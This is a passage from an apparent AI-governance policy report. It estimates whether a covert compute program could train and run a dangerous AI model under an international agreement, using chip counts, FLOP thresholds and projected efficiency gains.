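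### Whether it would be enough to be dangerous

A hidden program could build something that an agreement was meant to prevent without matching the frontier. In 180 days, 100,000 H100e could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training about 160 times. Even the 27,000 H100e in the domestic scenario could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that no known model had reached before 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, so a hidden program could carry out a training run of a size that is now fairly common.

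The same chips could then run the finished model. At the speed DeepSeek reported for its R1 model on H800s, 100,000 H100e could run about 3.7 million copies at once, each producing 50 tokens a second. The program could run far fewer copies of a larger model, but it would still have many to write software, attack computer systems or do further AI research.

Some of that research would need little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that chips and data centers are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, but that the research needs relatively few chips. A program could test its ideas on a few hundred accelerators and save the rest for the final run. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the 75,000 H100e left after three years in the second scenario could do work that would take about 2 million today.

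Nobody has established how much compute a dangerous model needs, and the proposals in the table above differ by a factor of 1,000. If it needs 10²⁷ FLOP, the program with only old stock would have to train for more than a year, and the domestic one for more than three, which gives inspectors time to find them. If it needs 10²⁴ FLOP, both could reach that amount within two days.
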